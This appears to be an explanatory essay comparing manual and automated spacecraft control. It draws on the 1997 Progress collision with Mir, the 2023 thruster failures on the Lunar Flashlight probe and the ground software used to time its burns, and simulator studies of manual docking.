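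Analysts on the ground thought the picture might have been lost in March because someone had set the equipment up wrongly, or because the Kurs radar had interfered with the television signal. Burrough reports that controllers had left part of Kurs running during that attempt, which gave Tsibliyev the ship's distance and speed. For the next attempt, in June, they decided to turn it off completely. This removed a possible cause of interference, but it also removed the only instrument that measured the approach continuously. Tsibliyev would have a picture this time, but no continuous readings of distance and speed.

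In place of the radar, the crew had a handheld laser range finder and a stopwatch. Someone at a window was to find the approaching ship, measure its distance and measure it again later. The plan therefore depended on seeing the ship from a window at the right moments, but the station's modules and solar panels blocked much of the view.

### A tired crew and a reluctant pilot

Mir was eleven years old and breaking down. In the four months before the collision, the crew had fought a fire, endured several days of tropical heat in parts of the station and searched for antifreeze leaks in the cooling pipes. Tsibliyev counted two days off in that time. On 5 June he flew headfirst into a floating ball of antifreeze the size of a basketball, and the next day his vision was too blurred to read a computer screen. He then spent 12 nights wearing instruments for a sleep study, which ended the day before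 the test. He complained that the study kept him awake.

People on the ground noticed the strain. A psychologist who followed the crew's radio conversations told Maass (*Messages From Mir*, 1997) that Tsibliyev's vocabulary had shrunk and his grammar had worsened. Viktor Blagov, the deputy flight director, asked the doctors whether Tsibliyev was fit for the test, and they approved it. Blagov later admitted to Burrough that the doctors had been under pressure, because they knew that the experiment would go ahead and that it was expected to save a lot of money.

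Tsibliyev had last practised on the TORU simulator four months earlier, before his launch, and Mir had no simulator aboard. *Collision in Space* reports that he ranked among the best TORU operators, but in January 1994 he had bumped a Soyuz into Mir at very low speed while flying round the station to photograph it. Burrough writes that the evening before the test, Tsibliyev told his flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, that it was dangerous. NASA did not object, because its managers hardly knew what the test involved. Jim Van Laak, the second in charge of NASA's Mir programme, said that his office had heard it called a TORU test, which sounded routine.

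All this is good evidence that Tsibliyev was exhausted, but it does not show that a week's rest would have prevented any particular mistake.

### The approach on 25 June

To make the approach safer, the planners aimed the returning Progress at a point about 1 km behind Mir instead of at the station, and shifted its path 400 m to one side of Mir's orbital plane. These changes also made the approach harder to fly, and Tsibliyev had not practised it recently. When he took over at 6 km, the ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5.0, apparently by accident.

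Neither speed was reckless at that distance. A cautious American rule of thumb limits closing speed to 0.1 percent of the remaining distance per second, which allows 6 m/s at 6 km but only 0.4 m/s at 400 m. A ship that starts at 6.5 m/s therefore has to lose nearly all its speed on the way in. The Russian plan called for a faster approach than this rule allows. Simulator studies suggest that trained pilots can manage such speeds, but the plan still depended on braking at the right times. Controllers had also told Tsibliyev to save fuel for a later inspection flight around Mir, which gave him a reason to brake as little as possible.

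He flew the ship by hand for about 16 minutes, mostly out of radio contact with the ground. If the ship covered 6 km in that time, it averaged 6.25 m/s, so it can't have slowed much until near the end.

The Progress approached from above with its camera pointing down, and Mir appeared as a small dot among moving clouds. At first Tsibliyev was not sure which dot it was, and for a long time it did not seem to grow. In the cockpit conversation reproduced in Burrough's book on Mir, Tsibliyev said the ship seemed to be standing still and wondered whether to add another metre per second, and Lazutkin thought he should. *Collision in Space* warns that the book, which is the source of this account, takes the liberties of historical fiction, so the exact words may be unreliable. But the impression is consistent with the geometry. In the first minute at 6.5 m/s, the distance shrinks from 6,000 to 5,610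 m and the image grows by 7 percent. At the planned 5.0 m/s it would have grown by 5 percent. To notice that the ship was 30 percent too fast, Tsibliyev would have had to see a difference of less than 2 percent in the size of a dot.

*Collision in Space* describes two more difficulties. The camera had a narrow field of view, so Tsibliyev often had to turn the ship to keep Mir in the picture, which made sideways drift harder to notice. Firing the thrusters to turn the ship could also push it forward and increase a closing rate that was already too high.

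Lazutkin took the range finder from window to window in two modules but saw only Mir's hull and the stars. Foale, at a small window in a third module, did not see the Progress either. Meanwhile the image had begun to grow. Tsibliyev believed the approach was going to plan and braked briefly twice, about two minutes apart. At about 250 m he realised the ship was moving much too fast. He held the braking lever down and thrust downwards to try to get past the station. Lazutkin then saw the Progress come out from behind a solar panel, called out a distance of 150 m and sent Foale to the Soyuz, the crew's escape craft. About a minute after the continuous braking began, the Progress hit Spektr's solar panels and hull at about 3 m/s.

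### How late was the braking?

The published figures are rounded, and the ship was also moving sideways, so the following calculation is an illustration and not a reconstruction. Assume that the Progress flew straight at the station and braked evenly over the last 250 m, which took it 60 seconds, and that it hit at 3 m/s. Its average speed was then 250/60, or 4.17 m/s. With even braking, the average lies halfway between the first speed and the last, so

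speed when braking began: 2 × 4.17 − 3 = 5.33 m/s

deceleration: (5.33 − 3) / 60 = 0.039 m/s²

stopping distance: 5.33² / (2 × 0.0389) = about 365 m.

The ship needed about 115 m more braking distance than it had. At 5.33 m/s it covers 115 m in 22 seconds, so Tsibliyev began to brake about 20 seconds too late.

The same deceleration would have stopped a ship moving at 4.4 m/s within 250 m. On these assumptions, the Progress was less than 1 m/s too fast to stop just in front of the station. At takeover, it had been moving 1.5 m/s faster than planned.

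Weak braking may have contributed to the collision. Discover reports that the ship was heavier than usual and the pressure in its braking thrusters was low, so Tsibliyev braked for longer. Somewhat stronger thrusters would not have prevented the collision, though. Braking at 0.05 m/s², the ship would still have needed 284 m to stop and would have hit Mir at almost 2 m/s.

Minutes after the collision, Tsibliyev told the ground that the ship had not braked and had started to accelerate. The illustration suggests why he could have believed this even though the thrusters were working. After 30 seconds of braking, the ship would have slowed from 5.3 to 4.2 m/s, but it would have been only 108 m from Mir. At that distance, Mir would have been growing on the screen about four times as fast as when the braking began, so the ship would have seemed to speed up to a pilot who had only the picture to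 go by.

### The manoeuvres that would have missed

*Collision in Space* names three immediate causes: the closing rate was high at the start, it was recognised late, and the final avoidance manoeuvre was wrong. The third finding is based on simulations that NASA ran after the accident. In many of them, a different manoeuvre would have carried the Progress clear of Mir. It would also have missed if Tsibliyev had made no avoidance manoeuvre.

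Braking could cause a collision if the approaching ship was also drifting sideways, because it would drift farther before it arrived. In the illustration, the last 250 m took 60 seconds with braking and would have taken 47 without it. At a sideways drift of 0.5 m/s, the ship would move another 6.5 m in those extra 13 seconds, easily enough to turn a near miss into a hit on a solar panel.

Tsibliyev believed that his steering had saved the crew. In July he said, in The Spokesman-Review's *Mir Commander Defends Actions, Cites Data Failure*, that he had been trying to brake and make the ship go by. He was sure that otherwise it would have hit the core module directly and killed all three men. The simulations, made afterwards, are better evidence of where an unsteered ship would have gone, because they calculated its path, while he was judging from a screen. They show that he chose the wrong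 manoeuvre, but not that he could have known this at the time. At 250 m he did not know the ship's path, and letting a seven-tonne ship come on at over 5 m/s in the hope that it would miss would have seemed reckless.

According to *Collision in Space*, the record of Tsibliyev's last thruster firings does not suggest that he was trying to abandon the docking. The analysis compares the accident to those in which pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground just short of the runway. But Tsibliyev said he wanted the ship to fly past Mir, which contradicts this reading. Foale's foot also struck Tsibliyev's left arm as Foale flew towards the Soyuz. Afterwards Lazutkin thought the knock had made the damage less severe, Tsibliyev thought it had not helped, and Foale thought it had made no difference. Blagov told Burrough that the videotapes showed no change in the ship's path, which supports Foale's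 view.

### Sealing Spektr

The emergency rules told the crew to leave Mir if the air pressure fell below 550 mm of mercury, from a normal level of about 760. At the rate air was escaping, they had about 28 minutes. Foale expected to evacuate because he thought the leak was in the core module or the adjoining Kvant module, neither of which the crew could seal off. But Lazutkin had seen the ship strike Spektr, and when he put his head into that module he heard the air hissing out.

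Eighteen cables ran through Spektr's hatchway and kept the hatch from closing. Lazutkin unplugged most of them and cut two with a small knife. The last one threw sparks when he started to cut it, because it carried power from Spektr's solar panels, so he had to find its plug. The hatch opened inwards, and the two men could not pull it shut against the rush of air. They tried a loose cover on the outside instead, and the air pressure pushed it tight. By then, about 11 minutes had passed since the impact. In a status report that day, NASA (1997) gave the lowest pressure in the rest of the station as 675 mm.

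The crew failed to see the cargo ship coming, but they saved the station because one of them happened to see where it hit. The collision also left Mir spinning with its main computer down. Foale held up his thumb against the stars to estimate how fast the station was turning, and ground controllers used his estimate to fire Mir's engines and stop most of the spin.

### Energia's verdict and the commander's defence

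Officials began to assign blame before any inquiry had finished. In August President Boris Yeltsin spoke of "a human factor, not equipment" (Los Angeles Times, 1997). In September Valery Ryumin, deputy director of Energia, the company that built and ran Mir, said that the cosmonauts would probably have to pay a fine. An official of the Russian Space Agency replied that the commission had not yet decided, according to the Associated Press.

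Ryumin set out Energia's case in a statement published by NASA Watch, a spaceflight news site. The statement drew on telemetry, video, the crew's recorded conversations and tests of the Progress after the collision. Energia found that the commander had not followed the written procedures. He had started braking too late and had not cancelled the ship's sideways motion, so at 400 m it was moving too fast both forwards and sideways. Ryumin said the commander should have acted at that point to ensure safety, but he decided to continue.

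Ryumin also admitted mistakes on the ground. Tsibliyev's good simulator results and earlier successes with similar procedures had encouraged Energia, which had accepted the Cosmonaut Training Center's suggestion to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Ryumin defended the decision to run the experiment, but conceded that the preparations had apparently been insufficient and that extra constraints could at least have guaranteed safety.

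Energia had an interest in this verdict because its own people had planned the test and it earned money from Mir. Tsibliyev had as strong an interest in rejecting it. He said correctly that he had received no data on his displays during the approach, but he called this an instrument failure, when controllers had deliberately switched Kurs off. *Mir cosmonauts hit back at their critics* (Womack, 1997) reports that he told a press conference in August that he had docked by hand only because the monitors for automatic docking were faulty. Energia, NASA and Foale all describe a planned test of manual control, so either he or the article was wrong on this point. He also complained more broadly that Mir lacked equipment because Russia lacked money, which fits the reason for the test.

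By the end of September a Russian commission had moved away from Ryumin's position. Its head said that overwork and insufficient training were key factors and that the commission blamed neither Tsibliyev nor mission control in its report, according to The Irish Times' *Overwork led to `Mir' problems, report says*. Foale told Spry in 2026 that it was unfair to put all the blame on Tsibliyev and that the root cause was an attempt to save money.

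*Collision in Space* also points to how Russia paid its cosmonauts. Since 1993 part of their pay had depended on completing the planned tasks, and Maass reports bonuses of a thousand dollars for a manual docking, when most mission control staff earned a few hundred dollars a month. A commander who broke off a docking could lose money, and Tsibliyev had already failed once, in March. The pay system was the same then, but he gave up because his screen was blank and he had no choice. In June the picture looked normal until about a minute before impact. The bonus may have made him more willing to continue, but the misleading picture is enough to explain why he did.

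After the accident, several cosmonauts tried a similar approach on the Russian TORU simulators, and some missed the docking target or hit the station. According to Andrey Malikov, whom *Collision in Space* quotes from a television documentary, the only one who braked successfully did so because he partly ignored the instructions. These reruns are not strong evidence against the plan, because in many of them the ship's centre of mass was set far from its normal position, apparently to test the theory that the crew had loaded the rubbish badly. A ship loaded that way is hard to control, but NASA's analysts found that the real ship's centre of mass was well within the acceptable range. Energia's own simulations before the flight had gone well. Neither set of simulations shows how often a rested pilot would have succeeded under the actual conditions of 25 June.

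### What the missing measurements explain

Tsibliyev had no reading of the closing rate. With one, he could have seen at takeover that the ship was 1.5 m/s too fast. By the figures used earlier for a 7,000 kg craft, removing the excess speed would have taken less than 4 kg of propellant. The late braking was therefore an error caused mainly by the lack of instruments. A computer would have had the same problem, since Kurs cannot steer without its radar. The next Progress, which still carried Kurs, docked automatically on 7 July.

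The sideways motion is a less clear case. Measurements of distance and closing rate would have helped little with it, because the pilot also had to tell from a poor picture whether the ship was drifting or turning. Training for this approach might have helped more.

The decision to continue is the hardest to excuse. Tsibliyev knew that he did not know the closing rate. The crew's only remaining method of measurement depended on seeing the ship from a window, and as it came near, nobody had managed to. A cautious pilot could have given up at that point. He might also have expected the planners to set a rule that the crew must break off by a certain time unless someone had measured the distance. An automatic system can apply such a limit without considering fuel, pay or a previous failure. The Moscow Times' *Aborted Space Link-Up* reported that the automatic system of another cargo ship, Progress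 M-24, broke off a docking 150 m from Mir in August 1994.

Crews also had to take over from Kurs at times. In October 1994 a Soyuz began to swing sideways near the end of an automatic approach to Mir, and its crew docked it by hand, according to a history of the Mir missions published by NASA. This docking and the earlier TORU dockings from within 200 m show that cosmonauts could take over successfully near the end of an approach. Energia treated such successes as evidence that Tsibliyev could fly the ship in from 6 km without radar, so it trusted him more than his record supported. He had less confidence in the test than Energia did, but he flew it anyway. Foale told Spry that nobody attempted that kind of docking again.

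## Lunar Flashlight, 2023: thruster commands sent by hand from Earth

Students at the Georgia Institute of Technology operated NASA's small spacecraft Lunar Flashlight in 2023. They had plenty of measurements, which Tsibliyev lacked, but their commands took between 4 and 30 seconds to take effect, whereas his reached the Progress almost at once. The spacecraft's thrusters were failing, and the students had to time burns to within about a second while it rotated once a minute. Operators chose and approved each command, and software on the ground worked out when to send it, so the arrangement lay between teleoperation and supervisory control.

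### Debris in the propellant lines

Lunar Flashlight was a spacecraft about the size of a briefcase. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, which aimed to find ice near the Moon's south pole. The craft left Earth on 11 December 2022 and had to change its speed by 77 m/s within a month to reach the planned lunar orbit. Each of its four thrusters had a nominal thrust of 0.1 newtons, about the weight of ten grams on Earth.

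Three motor-driven flywheels, called reaction wheels, controlled the craft's attitude. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the craft turns in the other. The wheels can also absorb an unwanted turning force (torque) by storing it as angular momentum. Once they reach their limit, or saturate, the craft starts to tumble, so operators fire thrusters now and then to remove the stored momentum.

*A Delicate Balance of Torque and Thrust* (McElrath, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes the first attempt to do this, two days after launch, which left the craft with more momentum than before. Thruster 1 had given almost no thrust, even though the automatic controller had lengthened its pulses to the maximum. The controller was built to balance four thrusters against one another, which it could do only if their thrust was predictable. The craft also had an automatic response that fired the thrusters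 whenever momentum grew too high. With faulty thrusters, this response could have saturated the wheels and caused the loss of the spacecraft, so the team disabled it and uploaded a simpler rule that cut power to the propulsion system when momentum passed a set limit.

Twelve days after launch, only Thruster 4 still worked fully. According to SpaceNews, the propulsion engineers Celeste Smith and Nathan Cheek told a conference in August 2023 that debris had blocked the propellant lines. The debris was probably titanium particles left inside a 3D-printed part. Smith said that cleaning and extra filters could have prevented the fault, but that the team had built the system under extreme schedule pressure.

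### One thruster and a slow rotation

Each of Lunar Flashlight's thrusters pushed with a force of 0.1 newtons along a line about 12 cm from the centre of mass, so one firing continuously produced a torque of 0.012 newton metres. Each reaction wheel could store 0.05 newton metre seconds of angular momentum and would have reached its limit in about four seconds, whereas a useful burn had to last many minutes.

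The team's answer was to rotate the whole craft about the line of thrust. The push then always points the same way in space, while the torque, which acts at right angles to that line, turns with the craft and cancels out over each full rotation. The wheels only have to carry the momentum in between. McElrath and colleagues give the condition for keeping that load steady:

T = W × H

Here T is the average torque from the thruster, W is the rate of rotation in radians per second, and H is the momentum stored in the plane perpendicular to the axis of rotation. Stored momentum keeps its direction in space until a torque acts on it, so from the rotating craft it appears to turn backwards at the rate W. If the thruster turns the momentum forwards at the same rate, it stays fixed relative to the craft.

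Thruster 4 fired one pulse of 0.15 seconds every second, for an average thrust of 0.027 newtons and an average torque of 0.00324 newton metres. The team wanted to store no more than 0.03 newton metre seconds, so

W = 0.00324 / 0.03 = 0.108 radians per second, or 6.2 degrees per second.

They chose 6 degrees per second, which is one turn a minute. A 20-minute burn would change the craft's speed by about 2.5 m/s.

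To store the right momentum before the main burn, the thruster fired for 10 seconds, while the craft rotated 60 degrees, and then paused for another 10 seconds. The firing stored exactly the amount H. During the pause, the craft turned until the thruster's torque was at right angles to the stored momentum, and the main burn could then begin. At the end, the same steps in reverse order emptied the wheels.

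In January 2023 the spacecraft carried out these burns from command sequences the team had written in advance, with no person in the loop. The team worked up from a rotation without thrust on 18 January to a 20-minute burn on the 28th. The next day, Thruster 4 lost most of its thrust about halfway through a burn, and operators watching from the ground switched off the propulsion system. Starr, Lightsey and Feigh (2025) write in *Work Models that Compute* that the operators did this shortly after the drop, but McElrath and colleagues list 1,078 seconds of thrusting, which suggests a delay of several minutes.

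Thruster 3 took over with about a quarter of its rated thrust and failed within weeks. The team then ran the propellant pump backwards and forwards to shake debris loose. This sometimes restored thrust, but nobody could predict how much or for how long. A prewritten sequence depends on a thrust figure chosen in advance, so the team had to find a way to adjust burns in progress.

### One command cycle

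Mason Starr, the student who led operations, wrote a program called SMARTS for this purpose. Before each session, a stored sequence heated the thrusters, pointed the craft and started the rotation. The rotation could last only 20 minutes because the solar panels then faced away from the Sun. The operators first sent a test command to measure the delay between receiving data and the craft carrying out a command. The delay was 4 to 30 seconds. Radio use on the spacecraft and data processing on the ground must explain much of it, because light covers 9 million km in 30 seconds, more than twenty times the distance to the Moon. Starr and colleagues mention both causes but attribute the delay mainly to the travel time of light.

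Two operators, a flight director and a flight controller, then followed the craft's momentum and its angle of rotation (its phase) on a screen. They could not read the thrust directly, so a JPL navigator estimated it from the Doppler shift of the radio signal, and the operators typed the figure into SMARTS. They had to judge whether the thruster was producing any thrust, whether the momentum was within bounds and whether enough time remained for another burn. If thrust failed, they asked the propulsion engineers whether to reverse the pump.

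When the operators picked an action, SMARTS calculated the burn and prompted them for a go or no-go. Once they approved, it delayed sending the command so that the thruster would fire within one degree of the right phase. It also disabled buttons that would have sent commands in the wrong order. McElrath and colleagues thought that having the operators calculate the timing on the fly would probably have been unworkable.

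Suppose that data take 12 seconds to reach the ground and a command takes 12 seconds to reach the craft, as in a simulation that Starr and colleagues later ran. At 6 degrees per second, the craft turns 144 degrees in those 24 seconds. In the paper's convention, the thruster should fire at a phase of 180 degrees, where its torque exactly opposes the apparent swing of the momentum. SMARTS therefore has to send the command when the screen shows

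180 − 6 × 24 = 36 degrees.

An operator who waited for the screen to show 180 degrees would fire the thruster at 324.

Operators could safely hesitate over starting a main burn, because the right phase came round once a minute and missing it lost them only one of their 20 minutes. Stopping a bad burn was more urgent. With the same delays, at least 24 seconds passed between a change in thrust and any response from the ground, not counting the time operators took to decide. During that time, only the automatic cut-off protected the wheels.

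### The effect of an early or late burn

A timing error hardly affected the direction of thrust, because the craft was turning about that very line and the push pointed the same way at every phase. The danger lay in the momentum. If the main burn starts too early or too late by an angle δ, the geometry of the rotating burn gives a greatest stored momentum of

H × (1 + 2 sin(δ/2)).

With the January figures, H is 0.03 newton metre seconds and the cut-off was usually 0.04. An error of one second, or 6 degrees, harmlessly raises the peak to 0.033. An error of 3.2 seconds raises it to the cut-off, which ends the burn. At 10 seconds the peak would be 0.06, more than a single wheel could store, and if the wheels saturated, the craft would tumble and lose the direction of thrust as well. For the operator in the example, who was 24 seconds late, the peak would be 0.087.

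A wrong estimate of the thrust also upset the balance, since T would no longer equal W × H. Good timing could not correct this, so the operators needed a new estimate whenever the thruster's behaviour changed.

### Moving the work to the spacecraft

Starr and colleagues asked whether the spacecraft could have done this work better by itself. They drew on work domain analysis, a method that describes the purposes, tasks and equipment of a workplace without first deciding who does what. Their simulation software also lists tasks separately from the people and machines, so a researcher can reassign a task and rerun the same scenario. They modelled 21 actions, from calculating a burn to reversing the pump, along with the physics of the rotating craft.

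In the scenario, a thruster weakens sharply after five minutes and then stops, and reversing the pump restores about half of its original thrust. The authors ran it once with the tasks divided as in flight and once with all of them on the spacecraft. They took the times for ground control from videos of real sessions:

| Task | Under ground control | On the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the thrust | 30 s (JPL navigator) | 1 s |
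| Decide whether to reverse the pump | 30 s (propulsion engineers) | 1 s |
| Stop a burn | 15 s (on the operators' order) | 1 s |
| Check for excess momentum | 10 s (SMARTS, for the operators) | 1 s |
| Calculate a burn | 5 s (SMARTS, for the operators) | 0 s |

The times for ground control exclude the radio delay. When people on Earth sent the commands, the craft fired for two minutes at nominal thrust and one at reduced thrust, and half of its stored momentum was still in the wheels at the end. Under automatic control, it fired for more than six minutes at nominal thrust and had time to remove all the momentum from the wheels.

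The authors call this result unsurprising, and much of it follows from the times they put into the model. The simulated spacecraft also had an accelerometer, which the real one lacked, and always had an exact value for its thrust. The model left out the time operators spent checking and confirming commands, which made ground control look faster than it was. Operators used SMARTS only twice in flight, both times with almost no thrust, so the flight data could not test the result. The authors instead compared their model with the failed burn of 29 January, which had run from a prewritten sequence on a different thruster. They also regretted skipping the work domain analysis and building the model from operating procedures. For example, the model treated updating the thrust estimate as a single action, when it actually took seven exchanges between people and software.

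The paper was meant to test two modest changes. One was to queue commands on board until the craft reached a chosen phase of its rotation. A command could then arrive at any time during the previous turn, and the delay would no longer affect its timing. The other was to store commands that would take effect when a telemetry measurement met a condition. The automatic momentum cut-off already worked this way, and a similar rule could have stopped a weak burn without waiting for the ground. Both changes would very probably have saved time, but the simulation covered only the extreme case in which the spacecraft did everything, so it did not measure the gain from either change alone.

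They also did not recommend which tasks to leave to people. In their second run they gave the spacecraft even the decision to reverse the pump, and they left the search for the best division of tasks to future work. Judging by their figures, the timing of burns and the decision to stop them seem the best tasks to automate first, because delay does the most harm there and the rule is simple. Reversing the pump is a weaker candidate, since it was a risky remedy for a fault that the engineers did not fully understand.

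Software for such rules has become easier to obtain. Lunar Flashlight's flight software used F Prime, a framework from JPL, as Cohen (2020) noted before the launch. JPL's documentation for F Prime now describes a sequencer that can choose between commands based on telemetry. Starr has since turned to helping the operators. His thesis proposal, *Embedding Expertise into Interfaces* (2026), describes a display for the students who will run another NASA satellite. The display uses a physics-based model of the spacecraft to show novices how its parts affect one another, and Starr plans to test whether it helps them understand what the craft is doing.

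### Who devised the procedure

Both runs of the simulation used a procedure that people devised after launch, when the planned automatic control had failed. It included the rotating burn, the pump reversal and the rules for choosing between them. The simulated spacecraft carried out this procedure faster, but it could not have devised it. A Lunar Flashlight with only its original automation would probably have kept firing faulty thrusters to unload its wheels, and might have been lost in its first weeks.

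The team also had to find out whether the rotating burn would work. After what McElrath and colleagues call a sleepless night, they calculated that the rotation would not starve the thrusters by flinging propellant away from the tank's outlet. When longer burns showed growing attitude errors, they consulted Blue Canyon Technologies, which had supplied the attitude controller. Within four days, including a weekend, the company found that its software limited the torque the wheels could apply during a rotation, because its designers had not expected the craft to rotate continuously with so much stored momentum. Meanwhile, JPL's mission designers kept finding new routes that needed less thrust. In *Operations Systems Engineering for the Lunar Flashlight Mission*, Hauge (2023) adds that besides sending commands, the students maintained models of the spacecraft's systems and coordinated the response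 to faults.

This work took days or weeks, and the people doing it had colleagues, test equipment and time to check their calculations. Beregovoi and Tsibliyev had none of these once their approaches began. The students were good at redesigning a manoeuvre, and they left the timing of its burns to a computer.

By the time SMARTS was ready, the thrusters were giving almost no thrust, so faster control could no longer have saved the mission. The team ran the pump at very high speed to force the debris out, and during the last rotating burn the pressure apparently burst a propellant line. According to *The Journey Of The Lunar Flashlight Propulsion System*, the thrusters had by then changed the craft's speed by just over 16 m/s in total. JPL's *NASA Calls End to Lunar Flashlight After Some Tech Successes* (2023) announced the end of the mission on 12 May. Five days later the craft passed Earth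 and headed into orbit around the Sun.

NASA handed Lunar Flashlight over to Georgia Tech in August 2023. *LONEStar* (Krause, Thrasher and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team then used the spacecraft's star camera to work out its position from sightings of the planets, a method that needed no thrusters. The experiments ended in December 2023, and the spacecraft will come near Earth again in 2038.

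## Measured comparisons: docking simulators and remotely piloted aircraft

The flights of Beregovoi and Tsibliyev became well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often manual control goes badly. Measuring that requires counting the good approaches as well. Researchers can do this in simulators, where many people fly the same approach many times while a computer records the time taken, the propellant used and the errors made.

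A fair test of people against computers would also have a computer fly those approaches. None of the docking experiments described here did this for a whole approach. A Chinese experiment came closest, with the computer controlling the craft's orientation and the pilot controlling its position. The experiments therefore show a good deal about what makes manual docking better or worse, but much less about whether full automation would do better.

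### Ten students and a speed limit

NASA's shuttle pilots kept their closing speed to 0.1 percent of the remaining distance per second, the cautious rule that the Mir planners exceeded. Brody (1988), in *Spacecraft Flight Simulation*, asked whether the rule was too cautious. Ten students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) steered a simulated five-tonne craft towards a space station from 304.8 m (1,000 feet) away. Each student made two approaches starting at 0.3 m/s, the speed the rule prescribes at that distance, and then ten at each of the starting speeds 3, 5, 7 and 9 m/s. For the last ten approaches, which started at 3 m/s, the students had only the picture, without readings of distance or closing rate.

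To dock, the craft had to arrive at 0.05 to 0.15 m/s and no more than 23 cm off centre. The task was much easier than a real docking because the students controlled only forward and vertical movement, so they never had to turn the craft or stop a sideways drift.

Brody calculated that each change of 1 m/s would use 1.82 kg of propellant. If a craft reaches its starting speed at once, keeps it all the way and then stops at once, the least it can use is:

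| Starting speed | Shortest time | Least propellant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 1,016 s | 1.1 kg |
| 3 m/s | 102 s | 10.9 kg |
| 5 m/s | 61 s | 18.2 kg |
| 7 m/s | 44 s | 25.5 kg |
| 9 m/s | 34 s | 32.8 kg |

An approach that follows the rule throughout takes about 45 minutes. The students averaged at most half that, and their quickest dockings took less than two minutes. All ten used more propellant at higher starting speeds.

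Brody writes in his summary that the students cut the cost of a docking nearly in half and the time by more than 96 percent, but they did not do both in the same approaches. He priced propellant at its launch cost of $3,500 per kilogram and the time of two astronauts at about $10 per second. At those prices, the minimum propellant for an approach at 9 m/s costs about $115,000, while an entire approach under the rule costs about $37,000, including both propellant and time. The students saved money when they started at 0.3 m/s and held that speed for most of the way instead of slowing down in steps. Brody acknowledges in his discussion that the time saved in the faster approaches was never worth as much as the extra propellant.

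Some students failed in more than a tenth of their attempts. Brody notes that these included early attempts and attempts made while tired, and that many of the "crashes" exceeded the limits by millimetres or millimetres per second. The failures were also partly due to the simulator, which accepted a command only about once a second. Its smallest vertical push changed the speed by 0.05 m/s, almost as much as the 0.06 m/s limit on vertical drift at contact. As a result, some students overcorrected back and forth.

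Brody also looked separately at the six students with the fewest failures. Together they failed once at 7 m/s and twice at 9 m/s. He argues that the best performers matter most, because a space agency can choose its pilots. That is fair, but he chose the six by their failures in these same runs, which partly guaranteed a good result. Three failures in 120 fast approaches would also be a poor record for a crewed ship arriving at a station. A more useful finding is that the students who took longer did not fail less. Those who were quick and economical on average were mostly among the safest, presumably because they were better at the task.

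Without the readings of distance and speed, students failed 80 percent more often than in the other approaches at 3 m/s, and seven of the ten used more propellant. They had practised most by then, so the readings may help more than these results suggest. Brody concluded that accurate readings were helpful but unnecessary for a trained pilot. The rise in failures is a reason to doubt that. His students also had an easier view than Tsibliyev did, since they began at a twentieth of his distance and saw a fully lit station against a black background.

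No computer flew these approaches for comparison. Brody points out that a computer could have calculated the path that took the least fuel or the least time, and that his students had no such help.

### Airline pilots and two kinds of thruster control

In *Measurement of Performance Using Acceleration Control and Pulse Control*, Brody and Ellis describe a test of teleoperation with nine commercial airline pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots sat in a mock-up of a station control room and steered an uncrewed vehicle towards the station from 50, 100 or 150 m. Each pilot flew 72 approaches, for a total of 648, and repeated any that failed.

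In half of the approaches, each push on the hand controller changed the vehicle's speed by a fixed amount, and the pilot had to release the controller before the next push (pulse control). In the other half, the thrusters fired for as long as the pilot kept pushing the controller (acceleration control). NASA told its shuttle pilots to use pulses, presumably to save propellant. In the experiment, the pilots docked sooner with pulses but used less propellant with acceleration control, probably because that method let them make finer adjustments. Neither method led to more failures than the other.

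The order of practice also mattered. Pilots who began with pulses later docked faster under acceleration control than pilots who had begun with acceleration control. Researchers who compared the two methods in only one order could therefore mistake an effect of training for a difference between the controls.

Practice made the pilots faster but did not reduce their forward and backward speed changes, which added up to an average of 7.7 m/s per approach in the first half of their trials with each method and 8.9 m/s in the second half. The average starting distance was 100 m and an approach took around 100 seconds, so as a rough estimate, a craft needs about 1 m/s to get going and 1 m/s to stop, or 2 m/s in total. A real approach needs somewhat more, because the craft has to slow down well before contact and fly faster earlier to make up the time. Even so, the pilots seem to have used about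 three times as much as a smooth approach of the same length would have needed.

The pilots also wasted propellant in a way that a computer would not. Every approach began exactly in line with the docking port, and nothing in the simulated orbit pushed the vehicle sideways, but the pilots accidentally moved the controller sideways and then had to stop the drift. They used more sideways thrust from longer distances, most likely because longer approaches gave them more time to slip. Beregovoi wasted far more propellant in a similar accident, when his belt or foot moved the hand controller.

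Real flights have also used excess propellant. Brody and Ellis report that the ten Gemini rendezvous used between 1.52 and 4.28 times the theoretical minimum. An automatic system would also exceed the minimum, since it has to correct for imperfect measurements and thrusters, so these ratios are not a comparison between people and computers. The spread is still a problem, because a planner who cannot predict where in this range a rendezvous will fall has to load enough propellant for the worst case.

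### How cosmonauts' skill is scored

*Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment* (Johannes, Salnitski and colleagues, 2016) reports on five cosmonauts who flew simulated Soyuz dockings aboard Mir between 1996 and 2001, and twelve who did so aboard the International Space Station (ISS) between 2008 and 2011. The cosmonauts also flew the simulation before and after their missions. It showed them a picture of the station but no readings of distance or speed.

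The main measure was Kt, a coefficient of exactness that Russian instructors also use in regular training. The simulator follows twelve quantities: the distance between craft and station, five angles that describe how they are turned relative to each other, and the rate at which each of these six changes. Experts have set a safe range for every quantity. The software records the intervals in which a quantity leaves its range, and from these it calculates a score for each phase of the flight. It then combines the phases in a weighted average:

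Kt = Σ bᵢ(1 − e^(−tᵢ/25))Kᵢ / Σ bᵢ(1 − e^(−tᵢ/25))

Here Kᵢ is the score for one phase, tᵢ is how long the phase lasted, and bᵢ is the importance the experts gave it. A full flight from one docking port to another has five phases. The craft backs off, steadies itself, flies around the station, steadies itself again and makes the final approach. The experts rated the importance of these phases, in order, as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The term in brackets gives short phases less weight. A phase with tᵢ = 25 counts for 63 percent of its full weight, and one with tᵢ = 100 counts for 98 percent.

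The flights in the experiment consisted of the last three phases. If a cosmonaut scores 0.9 for flying around the station, 0.8 for steadying the craft and 0.6 for the final approach, and all three phases are long, the result is

(2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.75.

A cosmonaut can therefore partly make up for a poor final approach with good flying earlier, even though a collision is most likely during the final approach. For this reason, Johannes and colleagues also report the final approach score separately, and they pass a docking only if every distance and speed at contact is within its limits. They left propellant out of the analysis, so a high score does not mean that the pilot used little of it.

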